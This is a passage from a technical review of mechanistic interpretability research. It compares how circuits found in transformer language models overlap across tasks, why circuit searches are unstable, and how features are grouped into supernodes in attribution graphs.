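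The choice of zero ablation matters less, since with mean ablation the gaps for component circuits stayed small and those for neuron circuits grew (last row of the table). Accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for components and at least 0.80 for neurons. But both methods replace a varying activation with a constant, so replacement values taken from individual corrupted prompts could still give a different result.

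The choice of scoring method has a larger effect. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. At the component scale, two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks are more alike than an EAP-IG and a RelP circuit for the same task. The contrast between the scales appears under both methods, so it is more credible than any particular list of components.

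### The tasks that don't fit

On indirect object identification, removing the neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged. One likely reason is that Li and Subramani's neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they can't include attention heads like those in Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task. The component and neuron circuits therefore differ in the kind of unit they contain as well as its size.

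Features provide a second explanation, because the residual stream also contains the attention heads' output. Removing the 256 features that recur across these sentences left Gemma 2 2B's accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of each sentence's own features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. Here, the rule that keeps only recurring units discards those that determine the answer.

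Boolean logic shows little necessity at any scale, but accuracy had little room to fall. In the feature experiments, Gemma 2 2B answered 51 per cent of these questions correctly, and guessing between "true" and "false" would give 50 per cent.

Of the six tasks, only addition had a clearly specific set of components. Li and Subramani divided each pair of component circuits into a shared part and the parts unique to each task, this time keeping only components that appeared for every prompt. Removing the components unique to addition cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the unique components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more, and removing the shared part did the most damage. Whole components can therefore separate some tasks, at least when the task is as distinctive as arithmetic.

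### Coarse units or shared machinery?

When the circuits for two tasks share an MLP block, the tasks may be using different features inside it, and the circuits overlap only because the block is too large a unit. Another possibility is that both tasks need the same operation. The overlap then reflects how the model works, and a finer description should preserve it. Li and Subramani consider both explanations possible.

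Their study of Llama-3.2-3B gives some support to the second. All six EAP-IG task circuits in this model share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head sends 76 per cent of its attention from the last token to the start of the text, which is common for heads that contribute little. Another attends to the tokens most relevant to the task, with 34 per cent of its attention going to the digits in addition problems and 47 per cent to the names in indirect-object sentences. The third divides its attention between the start of the text and the prompt, and tends to favour the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These roles look general, but Li and Subramani didn't analyse the 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the overlap.

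*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides stronger evidence that tasks can share an operation. It compares the GPT-2 Medium circuits for indirect object identification and Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt gives one worked example, then describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) belong to both. The indirect object identification circuit works much as it does in GPT-2 Small. The Colored Objects circuit also detects a repeated word and copies the answer with mover heads, but instead of inhibition heads it has "content gatherer" heads, which pick out the object in question.

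GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a negative mover head, which suppresses whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes.

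Some of this improvement follows directly from the intervention, because the experimenters used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Redirecting only the negative mover head, which directly lowers the logits of the wrong colours, raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. The inhibition heads provide a better test because they work mainly through other heads, and redirecting only those raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent. In the combined intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. Both changes were expected from the circuit for names, and overlap alone couldn't have established them.

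Merullo and colleagues also found much less overlap with unrelated tasks. Only 17 to 22 per cent of the components in the circuit for the greater-than task belonged to either of the other two circuits, and the figure for naming capital cities was 25 per cent. Li and Subramani found a large overlap between unrelated tasks, but the two studies count different components. MLP blocks account for most of the overlap in Li and Subramani's circuits, while the circuits for names and colours contain only attention heads, because Merullo and colleagues left the MLP blocks running while they searched.

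Overlap also depends on the size of the model. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, five of the top ten heads for the names task behaved as mover or negative mover heads on the colour task. Two tasks can therefore use the same procedure through different heads. They can also use the same MLP block for different purposes.

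Circuits for different tasks can also overlap because the tasks require the same form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tested whether heads chosen on symbolic prompts also matter on prompts in ordinary language and found partial reuse. But the paper notes that both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might combine evidence or just process the answer. The same doubt applies to Li and Subramani's multiple-choice tasks. Under RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors and the ARC tasks have Jaccard indices of 0.46 to 0.86, although CopyColors requires reading a colour from the prompt and the ARC tasks require scientific knowledge.

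### Combining fine-grained circuits

If shared machinery is real, it should also appear in circuits made of small units. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for it in a 58-million-parameter transformer they had trained on ten string-editing tasks, such as copying, reversing or repeating a string. Their units are single entries in the output vectors of attention and feed-forward modules. They learned one set of gates per task from 16,000 examples, rather than finding a separate circuit for each example. Every circuit for a single-string operation scored at least 0.94 out of 1 for faithfulness. A circuit of small units can therefore describe a whole task, at least in a small model trained only on such tasks.

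Most pairs of circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.20 to 0.30, but circuits for related operations overlapped more. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols each kept about 16 per cent of the units. Their index was 0.42, compared with about 0.09 for two random sets of that size. Some of the excess could arise because both circuits use the same modules, but a small pool of units can't explain it.

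A large overlap between two circuits didn't mean that one could perform the other's task. The reversing circuit solved 1 per cent of swapping problems, and the swapping circuit solved 27 per cent of reversing problems. By contrast, the repeating circuit solved 90 per cent of copying problems, although its overlap with the copying circuit was only 0.27.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined circuits by keeping every unit that belonged to either one. On "echo" problems, where the model has to copy a string and repeat its last symbol, the repeating circuit solved 6 per cent, the reversing circuit 0 per cent, and the combined circuit 78 per cent. But combining them reduced accuracy on reversing from 96 to 10 per cent. The full model can already do every task, and a larger circuit contains more of it, so the gain on echo problems is evidence of composition only if adding the same number of random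 units would help less.

### Does the type of attention matter?

The results for components could also depend on the architecture. *Architecture, Not Scale*, a preprint by Venkatesh (2026), compares Pythia models, which use standard multi-head attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Each head in standard attention has its own queries, keys and values, while grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh tested three models from each family, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, and counted how many heads he had to remove to cause 80 per cent of the possible damage.

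| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 or more | 2 to 6 |
| Recalling facts | 4 to 135 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer heads and makes them more stable across inputs. However, removing a "head" means something different in the two model families. In Qwen2.5, the experiment removes a shared key–value head, which disables all the query heads that depend on it (six in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two). In each Qwen2.5 model, the five heads listed as most important for indirect objects all belong to one group, so the five entries are the same intervention.

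The advantage on indirect objects disappears when removals are counted in query heads, since one Qwen2.5 group contains more heads than the two to five removed from Pythia. On repeated sequences, six removals could disable up to 42 query heads if each affected a different group, compared with 22 and 28 heads in the two Pythia models that could do the task. The difference on facts is harder to explain by counting. But in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the same first-layer group matters most for both facts and indirect objects, so it may be needed for processing any text. Venkatesh's control, a random middle-layer head, can't rule this out.

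The evidence for stability has a similar weakness. Venkatesh compared results on the facts each model knew with results on the facts all three models in its family knew, and found that the most important head changed in the two larger Pythia models but not in Qwen2.5. However, the two sets were largely the same for Qwen2.5, where the shared set contained 230 of the 267 to 330 facts each model knew. For the two larger Pythia models, the shared set contained 84 of the 265 and 357 facts they knew. The families also received differently worded prompts for this task and, as Venkatesh acknowledges, differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. Isolating the effect of attention type would require training models that differ only in that respect and removing the same number of query heads from each.

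## Do two different circuits for one task mean two different mechanisms?

Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits vary far more from prompt to prompt than component circuits do. Some of this variation may arise because the model solves similar prompts in different ways. Some may also arise because the search has to pick one small set of units or edges, even if several sets would do equally well.

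*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces the instability to three steps that all searches for sparse circuits share: computing importance scores on individual prompts, combining them over a limited sample and applying a cut-off. The scores vary between prompts even when researchers measure them exactly instead of estimating them from gradients. The later steps amplify small fluctuations, because a slight change in the score of an edge near the cut-off can add it to the circuit or remove it.

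Redundancy makes this worse. When the model has two routes to the same answer, a search that removes edges one at a time drops one route and keeps the other, and a tiny difference in the data can determine which route it keeps.

### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a task fixed and varies only how often its words occur in the model's training data. In the task, Literal Sequence Copying, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. It should continue with the target, whether the words are rare or common.

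The researchers sorted words into four frequency bands with matching word lengths. For a fifth condition, the control, they sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They took three samples per condition and searched for a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

Their search method, ACDC, tests the edges between components one at a time by replacing each edge's signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If this changes the model's output by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the edge.

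| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band (%) | Accuracy on other bands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42 | 39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92 | 90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96 | 95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93 | 90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88 | 86 |

The overlap figures are Jaccard indices for edges. In every model, circuits for different frequency bands overlapped less than circuits for the same band. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the two more common bands, but circuits for the more common bands scored 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. A researcher could take this as evidence of a separate mechanism for rare words.

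However, even two circuits for the same band differ a great deal. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges recurred in all three circuits for a band, yet a circuit found on one sample worked just as well on another. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on other bands, the circuits lost only one to three points of accuracy on average.

The edges that appeared in all five conditions, which the paper calls the universal core, kept 71 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. Adding the edges found in three or four of the conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M. In those models, this larger shared core therefore performs almost exactly as well as the full circuits, without any edges unique to one band.

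Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured whether a band's additional edges mainly help that band. If $\Delta_b$ is the accuracy that these edges add to the universal core on their own band $b$, and $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ is what they add on another condition $b'$, their transfer efficiency is

$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b} \Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

A value of 1 means that the added edges help all conditions equally, and a value near 0 means that they help only their own condition. The averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. The measure seems to cover everything in a band's circuit outside the universal core, although the paper describes the added edges as unique to one condition. In every model, the gain on a band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit, and in a separate breakdown, unique edges account for almost none of that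 gap. The measure confirms that whole circuits transfer, but it is weak evidence about the unique edges. A better reason to regard those edges as noise is that only 1 to 2 per cent of them recurred in all three samples.

The small advantage on a circuit's own band, 1.6 to 2.9 points, was statistically significant in all five models. It disappeared when the researchers set the removed signals to zero instead of using corrupted prompts, and they consider it a side effect of the corruption. But setting the signals to zero also left the three largest models close to chance, so an advantage would have been hard to detect in those models.

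They also swapped activations at the final token between prompts, both within and across bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94 per cent of the time in both cases. This figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, which was at or near the last layer in three of these models. A model may already have found the target by then, so the result shows that the models represent the answer in the same way across bands, but not that they find it in the same way.

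### Testing edges or testing their sources

The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide differences between circuits. Suppose head A sends information to heads B and C, which both write to the output, and the model needs both routes to get the right answer. A search returns a circuit with three of the four edges:

| Edge | In the circuit? | Signal in an edge-level test | Signal in a source-level test |
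|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| A → C | No | Corrupted | Kept |
| B → output | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| C → output | Yes | Kept | Kept |

An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges, so C receives a corrupted signal from A and the circuit gives the wrong answer. If a component has at least one selected outgoing edge, a source-level test keeps all of its outgoing edges. Because A → B is selected, this test also restores the missing edge A → C, and the circuit gets a perfect score. A circuit that included A → C but omitted A → B would get the same score.

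Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the universal core. Its accuracy was 12 to 62 per cent at edge level and 51 to 99 per cent at source level. The difference was 22 points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. The core leaves out many edges the circuits need, so the difference would be smaller for a more complete circuit.

Source-level tests are suitable for claims about which components take part in a task, but misleading as evidence about particular connections. For example, Merullo and colleagues found a 78 per cent overlap between the circuits for names and colours, but they measured overlap in attention heads, so the connections between those heads could differ more.

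### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

A method that never finds specialisation would also have produced these results. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token set the rule. Under one rule, the model had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

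In six of the models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. ACDC circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. The parts specific to one rule did not help with the other, with a transfer efficiency of about −0.06. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use different kinds of component, but they might miss a subtler difference in a pretrained model.

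The researchers repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a distracting noun of the opposite number. Transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99 for the three bands they could match for word length. The edges shared by at least three of the five conditions again performed about as well as the full circuits. But circuits for different bands overlapped about as much as circuits for the same band, and circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger, so sampling noise explains most of the variation between circuits for this task.

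ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, a transferred circuit would keep it at both, and the test would miss the difference. The test could also miss a difference if rare and common words used different features inside the same component, such as an attention head. Bayat Makou and colleagues don't rule out either possibility. All their pretrained models also come from one family.

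### Families of circuits for one task

In other cases, the mechanism seems to change with the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits for individual sentences in the indirect object task. It found no single circuit for the task in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M or Gemma 2 2B. The circuits fell into a few families, depending on the structure or wording of the prompt.

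Their method, ACC++, explains why each attention head attends where it does. Using singular value decomposition, as Ahmad and colleagues did, it splits a head's score for a query vector $x_d$ and a key vector $x_s$ into

$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k \left(x_d^\top u_k\right)\left(v_k^\top x_s\right)$$

where $\Omega$ is the head's fixed matrix, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are pairs of directions and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of each pair. Both vectors are sums of what earlier components wrote. ACC++ treats each combination of an earlier component and a direction as a possible signal, ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention, and removes the strongest until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges into the head. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that wrote them. It needs no corrupted prompt, and the average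 circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small has 85 nodes and 154 edges.

In GPT-2 Small, the families depend on the order of the names. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is Justin, the first name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is Kelly, the second name. Name Mover Head 9.9 copies the answer in both cases, but the signals it receives in the two cases have negative cosine similarity. When the answer is Kelly, four earlier heads mark the name as the second item in a pair, and S-Inhibition Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". When the answer is Justin, other heads supply more general information about parallel structure.

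The negative similarity alone doesn't show that there are two mechanisms. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads signal which position to avoid. That position depends on the order of the names, so a single mechanism could send opposite signals in the two cases. The involvement of different earlier heads is better evidence, but a language model wrote the descriptions of what those heads signal, and only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that passed a statistical check. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another.

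The families in Pythia-160M depend on smaller changes in wording, such as "working at the" instead of "commuting to the". Most heads in one family's representative circuit received almost the same signals as their counterparts in the other's, so separate families can share much of their mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B, the prompt template had a weaker effect on the circuits.

The two studies are compatible because they vary different things. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change what the model has to do to copy a sequence, but reversing two names changes which cues identify the right one. The studies also compare circuits at different scales. When Franco and colleagues traced the names task in four languages, the model reused components but often sent language-specific signals. Comparing edges between components could miss this difference, because an edge can stay in place while the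 signal it carries changes.

### Explaining one answer

A circuit for multiple-choice questions in general might explain how a model copies the letter of its chosen option, but not why it picked a particular diagnosis in a medical exam question. Wu and Barez therefore search for a circuit for each question, although they also find that a single attempt can easily fail.

Wu and Barez looked for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. With ordinary EAP-IG scoring, the circuits needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the model's total, to reach an average of 0.6 on their faithfulness measure. They then had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question, found a circuit from each of the ten versions, and kept the one that best matched the model's behaviour on the original. With this method, called Best-of-N sampling, circuits of 5,000 edges (1.3 per cent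 of the total) reached the same score. Averaging the edge scores over the ten versions didn't help, perhaps because it gives less weight to edges that matter only for the original wording.

Some of the improvement may be luck, because the method uses the same question to pick the best of ten circuits and to report the result. To check whether the circuits overlapped, Wu and Barez compared 500-edge circuits for one indirect-object sentence in GPT-2 Small, using other sentences from the dataset as paraphrases. All of them, including the circuit for the whole task, shared 66 edges. Random selections of that size would share almost none. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one found from the original sentence, so a search using only that sentence would have missed them.

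### One circuit, several descriptions

Even a complete list of a circuit's neurons and weights may not determine its coarse description. Consider an invented network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x+y), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 2x+2y-1), \qquad \text{output} = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
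|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each of the two neurons computes OR if we count any activation above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only its highest value as "on". We could therefore say that the first computes OR and the second AND, or the reverse. Either way, the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR, so both descriptions fit every input.

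An intervention can separate them. With only one input at 1, we replace the first neuron's activation with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes $3 \cdot 2 - 2 \cdot 1 = 4$, which counts as 1 if the threshold is 0.5. We would expect this if the first neuron computes OR, because OR is true whether one or both inputs are 1. If it computed AND, the output should have changed to 0.

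More than one candidate mechanism can pass intervention tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and listed all its possible circuits. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They then tested two candidate algorithms by looking for places in the network where swapping activations had the effects expected under each algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

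As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so testing a network on them rules out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to four gates. Language models handle far more varied inputs, but they also have more redundant routes. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in the XOR networks, and Méloux and colleagues see no good reason to reject an explanation just because it needs one more neuron than another.

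We therefore can't tell from a single fine-grained circuit which coarse description is right. An ACDC circuit for rare words is compatible with a mechanism specific to rare words and with one that handles all words. Bayat Makou and colleagues could favour the second explanation only after repeating the search and testing each circuit on the other bands. Likewise, we can't tell from a circuit for the sentence about Jack and Kelly whether the order of the names selects a different mechanism or only changes a value within the same one. Testing this would require swapping the signals between sentences with different name orders and checking which description predicts the model's answers.

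## Can small parts be grouped into larger ones without losing the explanation?

After finding a fine-grained circuit, researchers usually sort its features or neurons into supernodes, groups whose members seem to play the same role, and explain the behaviour through a handful of these groups. Ideally, a supernode would behave like the pairs in the toy network of twelve neurons, which were the same for both prompts of one task and different for the other task. Whether real groups do this depends on how researchers define "the same role".

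### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers drew an attribution graph and grouped its features by hand. In the grouped graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". The researchers concluded that the model does take the intermediate step, but also uses a more direct shortcut.

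A researcher forms these groups by reading the texts on which each feature is most active, checking which words it promotes or suppresses, and looking at its connections in the graph. The right grouping depends on the prompt. In the acronym example, the three "Digital" features form one group because only the word's first letter matters for the answer. On a prompt about capitalisation, the same group could hide the difference between "digital" and "Digital". Researchers at Anthropic tried to cluster features automatically, using the vectors the features write or their edges in the graph, but no single method produced all the groups the researchers needed. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours.

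Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features before testing the groups on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

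These experiments change every member of a group at once, so a group of ten features could pass even if only two of them had any effect. Causal abstraction, the formal account of when a coarse description is valid, is stricter and requires a group's effect to depend only on its overall state, not on which members are active. The Dallas prompt is also one of the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

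### Same meaning, same causes or same effects?

Two features can be alike in what they stand for, in what activates them or in what they do to the output. Suppose that these four invented features are active on the Dallas prompt and that their effects on the answer add up:

| Feature | Stands for | Input word that activates it | Change in the logit of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A | Texas | Dallas | +2.0 |
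| Texas B | Texas | Dallas | −1.5 |
| City | Dallas | Dallas | +0.5 |
| Capital | Capital cities | capital | +1.0 |

Grouping by meaning joins Texas A and Texas B. Their effects largely cancel, so removing the group lowers the logit by only 0.5 and the Texas step looks unimportant. Grouping by cause joins all three features that the word "Dallas" activates, so the city and the state become a single step. Grouping by the direction of the effect joins Texas A, City and Capital, which merges the path that identifies the state with the path that makes the answer a capital.

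Combining criteria doesn't solve the problem. If the members of a group must share both a cause and a direction, Texas B is correctly left ungrouped, but Texas A and City are still grouped together, which hides the step from Dallas to Texas.

### Clustering by causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this combined criterion automatically to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model in which the same team had earlier grouped 23 neurons for the Dallas question by hand. On each prompt, ADAG gives each neuron an attribution profile of two vectors. The input vector records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output vector records how much the neuron contributed to each of the model's five most likely next tokens.

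The usual evidence about a neuron is more local. It consists of the text around the token where the neuron is active and the words the neuron directly promotes. To see how much this leaves out, Arora and colleagues traced the activations of 128 neurons per layer on web text. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

For neurons $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, let $a_{ij}^{(c)}$ be the cosine similarity of their input vectors and $b_{ij}^{(c)}$ that of their output vectors, with negative values set to zero. The overall similarity is

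$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_{ij}^{(c)}\,b_{ij}^{(c)}}{a_{ij}^{(c)} + b_{ij}^{(c)}}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose circuits contain both neurons. The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is low if either similarity is low. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. If two neurons push the output in opposite directions, $b$ is zero and so is the fraction, which would keep Texas A and Texas B apart. ADAG then applies spectral clustering, a standard algorithm for dividing items into groups based on their similarities. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

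Arora and colleagues compared several ways of grouping neurons on prompts about state capitals, with 64 groups. They measured the share of neuron pairs within a group that had opposite effects on every output token. This share was 0.0 per cent with the harmonic mean, 0.5 per cent with an ordinary average and 10.3 per cent with k-means, a simpler clustering method, which also produced groups of very uneven size. But ADAG's groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which compares similarity within groups to similarity between them on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.19.

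A language model then writes descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, and another model predicts the group's profile from them. On the team's earlier hand-made groups for the Dallas prompt, the predictions correlated with the real output effects at 0.81 for machine-written descriptions and 0.65 for an expert's. The two did equally well on inputs. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because the pipeline generated 20 descriptions per group and kept the highest-scoring one.

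On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a 96.5 per cent probability. Setting most groups to zero barely changed the top answers. Removing a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4 per cent probability, which fits the label. Removing one labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1 per cent.

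The group labeled "Dallas Texas" may have the same problem as Texas A and City. A profile records only the two ends of the computation, the prompt's tokens and the possible answers. If a Texas neuron gets its information from a Dallas neuron, both trace back to the word "Dallas" and both may promote "Austin", so their profiles may be similar. The label doesn't establish that the group mixes the two steps, but the similarity score wouldn't prevent it. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation depends on keeping the two steps separate.

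### Grouping by responses to chosen prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group the features of a public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B by testing each one on a few extra prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probes about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method then records the token on which each feature is most active in each probe.

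Fixed rules use these records to assign each feature a role. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80 per cent of the probes is classed as a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on function words, such as "is" or "the", is classed as a "say" feature and named after a content word within seven tokens. Features with diffuse activity are classed as representing relationships, and most of the rest as representing broader concepts. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

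A single prompt isn't enough to label a feature. One feature peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it could be a detector for that word. On the probes, it peaks on several function words that come before "capital" or the name of a capital, and the method labels it "Say (capital)". But the rules use only activations, so a feature that suppressed capitals from the same positions could get the same label. The method would also group Texas A and Texas B together if they peaked on the same words.

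Birardi and Paulo therefore test the labels by swapping entities. To turn a question about Indiana into one about Minnesota, they suppress the features grouped under Indiana, its city and its capital, amplify those for Minnesota, and check whether the model names Saint Paul. Attention patterns can change during the swap, whereas the graph holds them fixed. One control uses random features from outside all the relevant groups, matched by layer and number. Another uses the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence. The paper reports 44,596 interventions, but its workshop abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596.

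| What the model must name | Pairs | Success with labelled groups (%) | Random features (%) | Most influential features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

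The labels clearly identify features that matter for the target answer. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, so a test that measured only suppression would have favoured the random features. The success rates are somewhat inflated because, for each pair, Birardi and Paulo count the best of seven combinations of groups and search for a strength that works. They also searched over strengths for the controls, so the comparison is fairer than the absolute rates.

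A swap can succeed without testing the intermediate step, because some combinations amplify only the groups for the answer. Features that promote "Austin" can produce "Austin" without the model using Texas. For state capitals, changing the city, state and capital together was the best choice in only 15 per cent of pairs.

Swaps are also poor at showing where a group should end. For the Dallas graph, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while human annotators had put 21 features into five. Birardi and Paulo made Dallas the target and used automatic groups from each of the other 49 states as the source. The swaps succeeded 40 times with the automatic Dallas groups and 38 times with the human ones, which gives almost no reason to prefer either set. The automatic groups do account for more of the graph, since 53 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the output passes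 through them, compared with 30 per cent for the human groups.

### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features. It first describes each feature, based on five texts that activate the feature and the words that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then names groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches of 50, and makes a final pass to merge, rename or drop groups. The model is instructed to keep a concept separate from saying it, and to choose a level of detail that suits the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, for example, neighbouring states could form one group while Texas stays separate. Grouping the features in one graph costs about 5 to 60 cents, depending on the graph's size.

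A test of the grouping method used Gemma 2 2B, single-layer transcoders and 100 prompts about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two others, the relevant features were in the graph but the method didn't group them, and in one the graph had no such features. Setting the recovered groups to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it.

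The interventions are important because GPT-5 mini also sees the prompt and the model's top predictions. It could infer from these that a question about Dallas and Austin involves Texas, then look for features to fit. The instructions require names to come from the feature descriptions, but the 97 per cent figure alone doesn't rule out this kind of guessing.

Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a description of a group, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for human groups and 81 per cent for automatic groups of similar size. The test favours groups whose members have similar descriptions, which is how the automatic method chooses them. That method ignores each feature's layer, token position and connections, whereas a person may have grouped features because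 of their place in the graph. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the human groups are worse.

Grouping also depends on having units that are easy to describe. When Patel and colleagues used Gemma's MLP neurons instead of transcoder features on the capitals prompts, the share of units that entered a group fell from 60 to 22 per cent. On a question about Burlington, the feature groups included one for Vermont, but the neuron groups did not.

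### Summing one feature over many positions

Merging can lose information even when all the nodes belong to the same feature. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images from text by removing noise in four steps. The model processes 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, so one feature can appear as hundreds of nodes, and a graph for an image feature typically has about 10,000.

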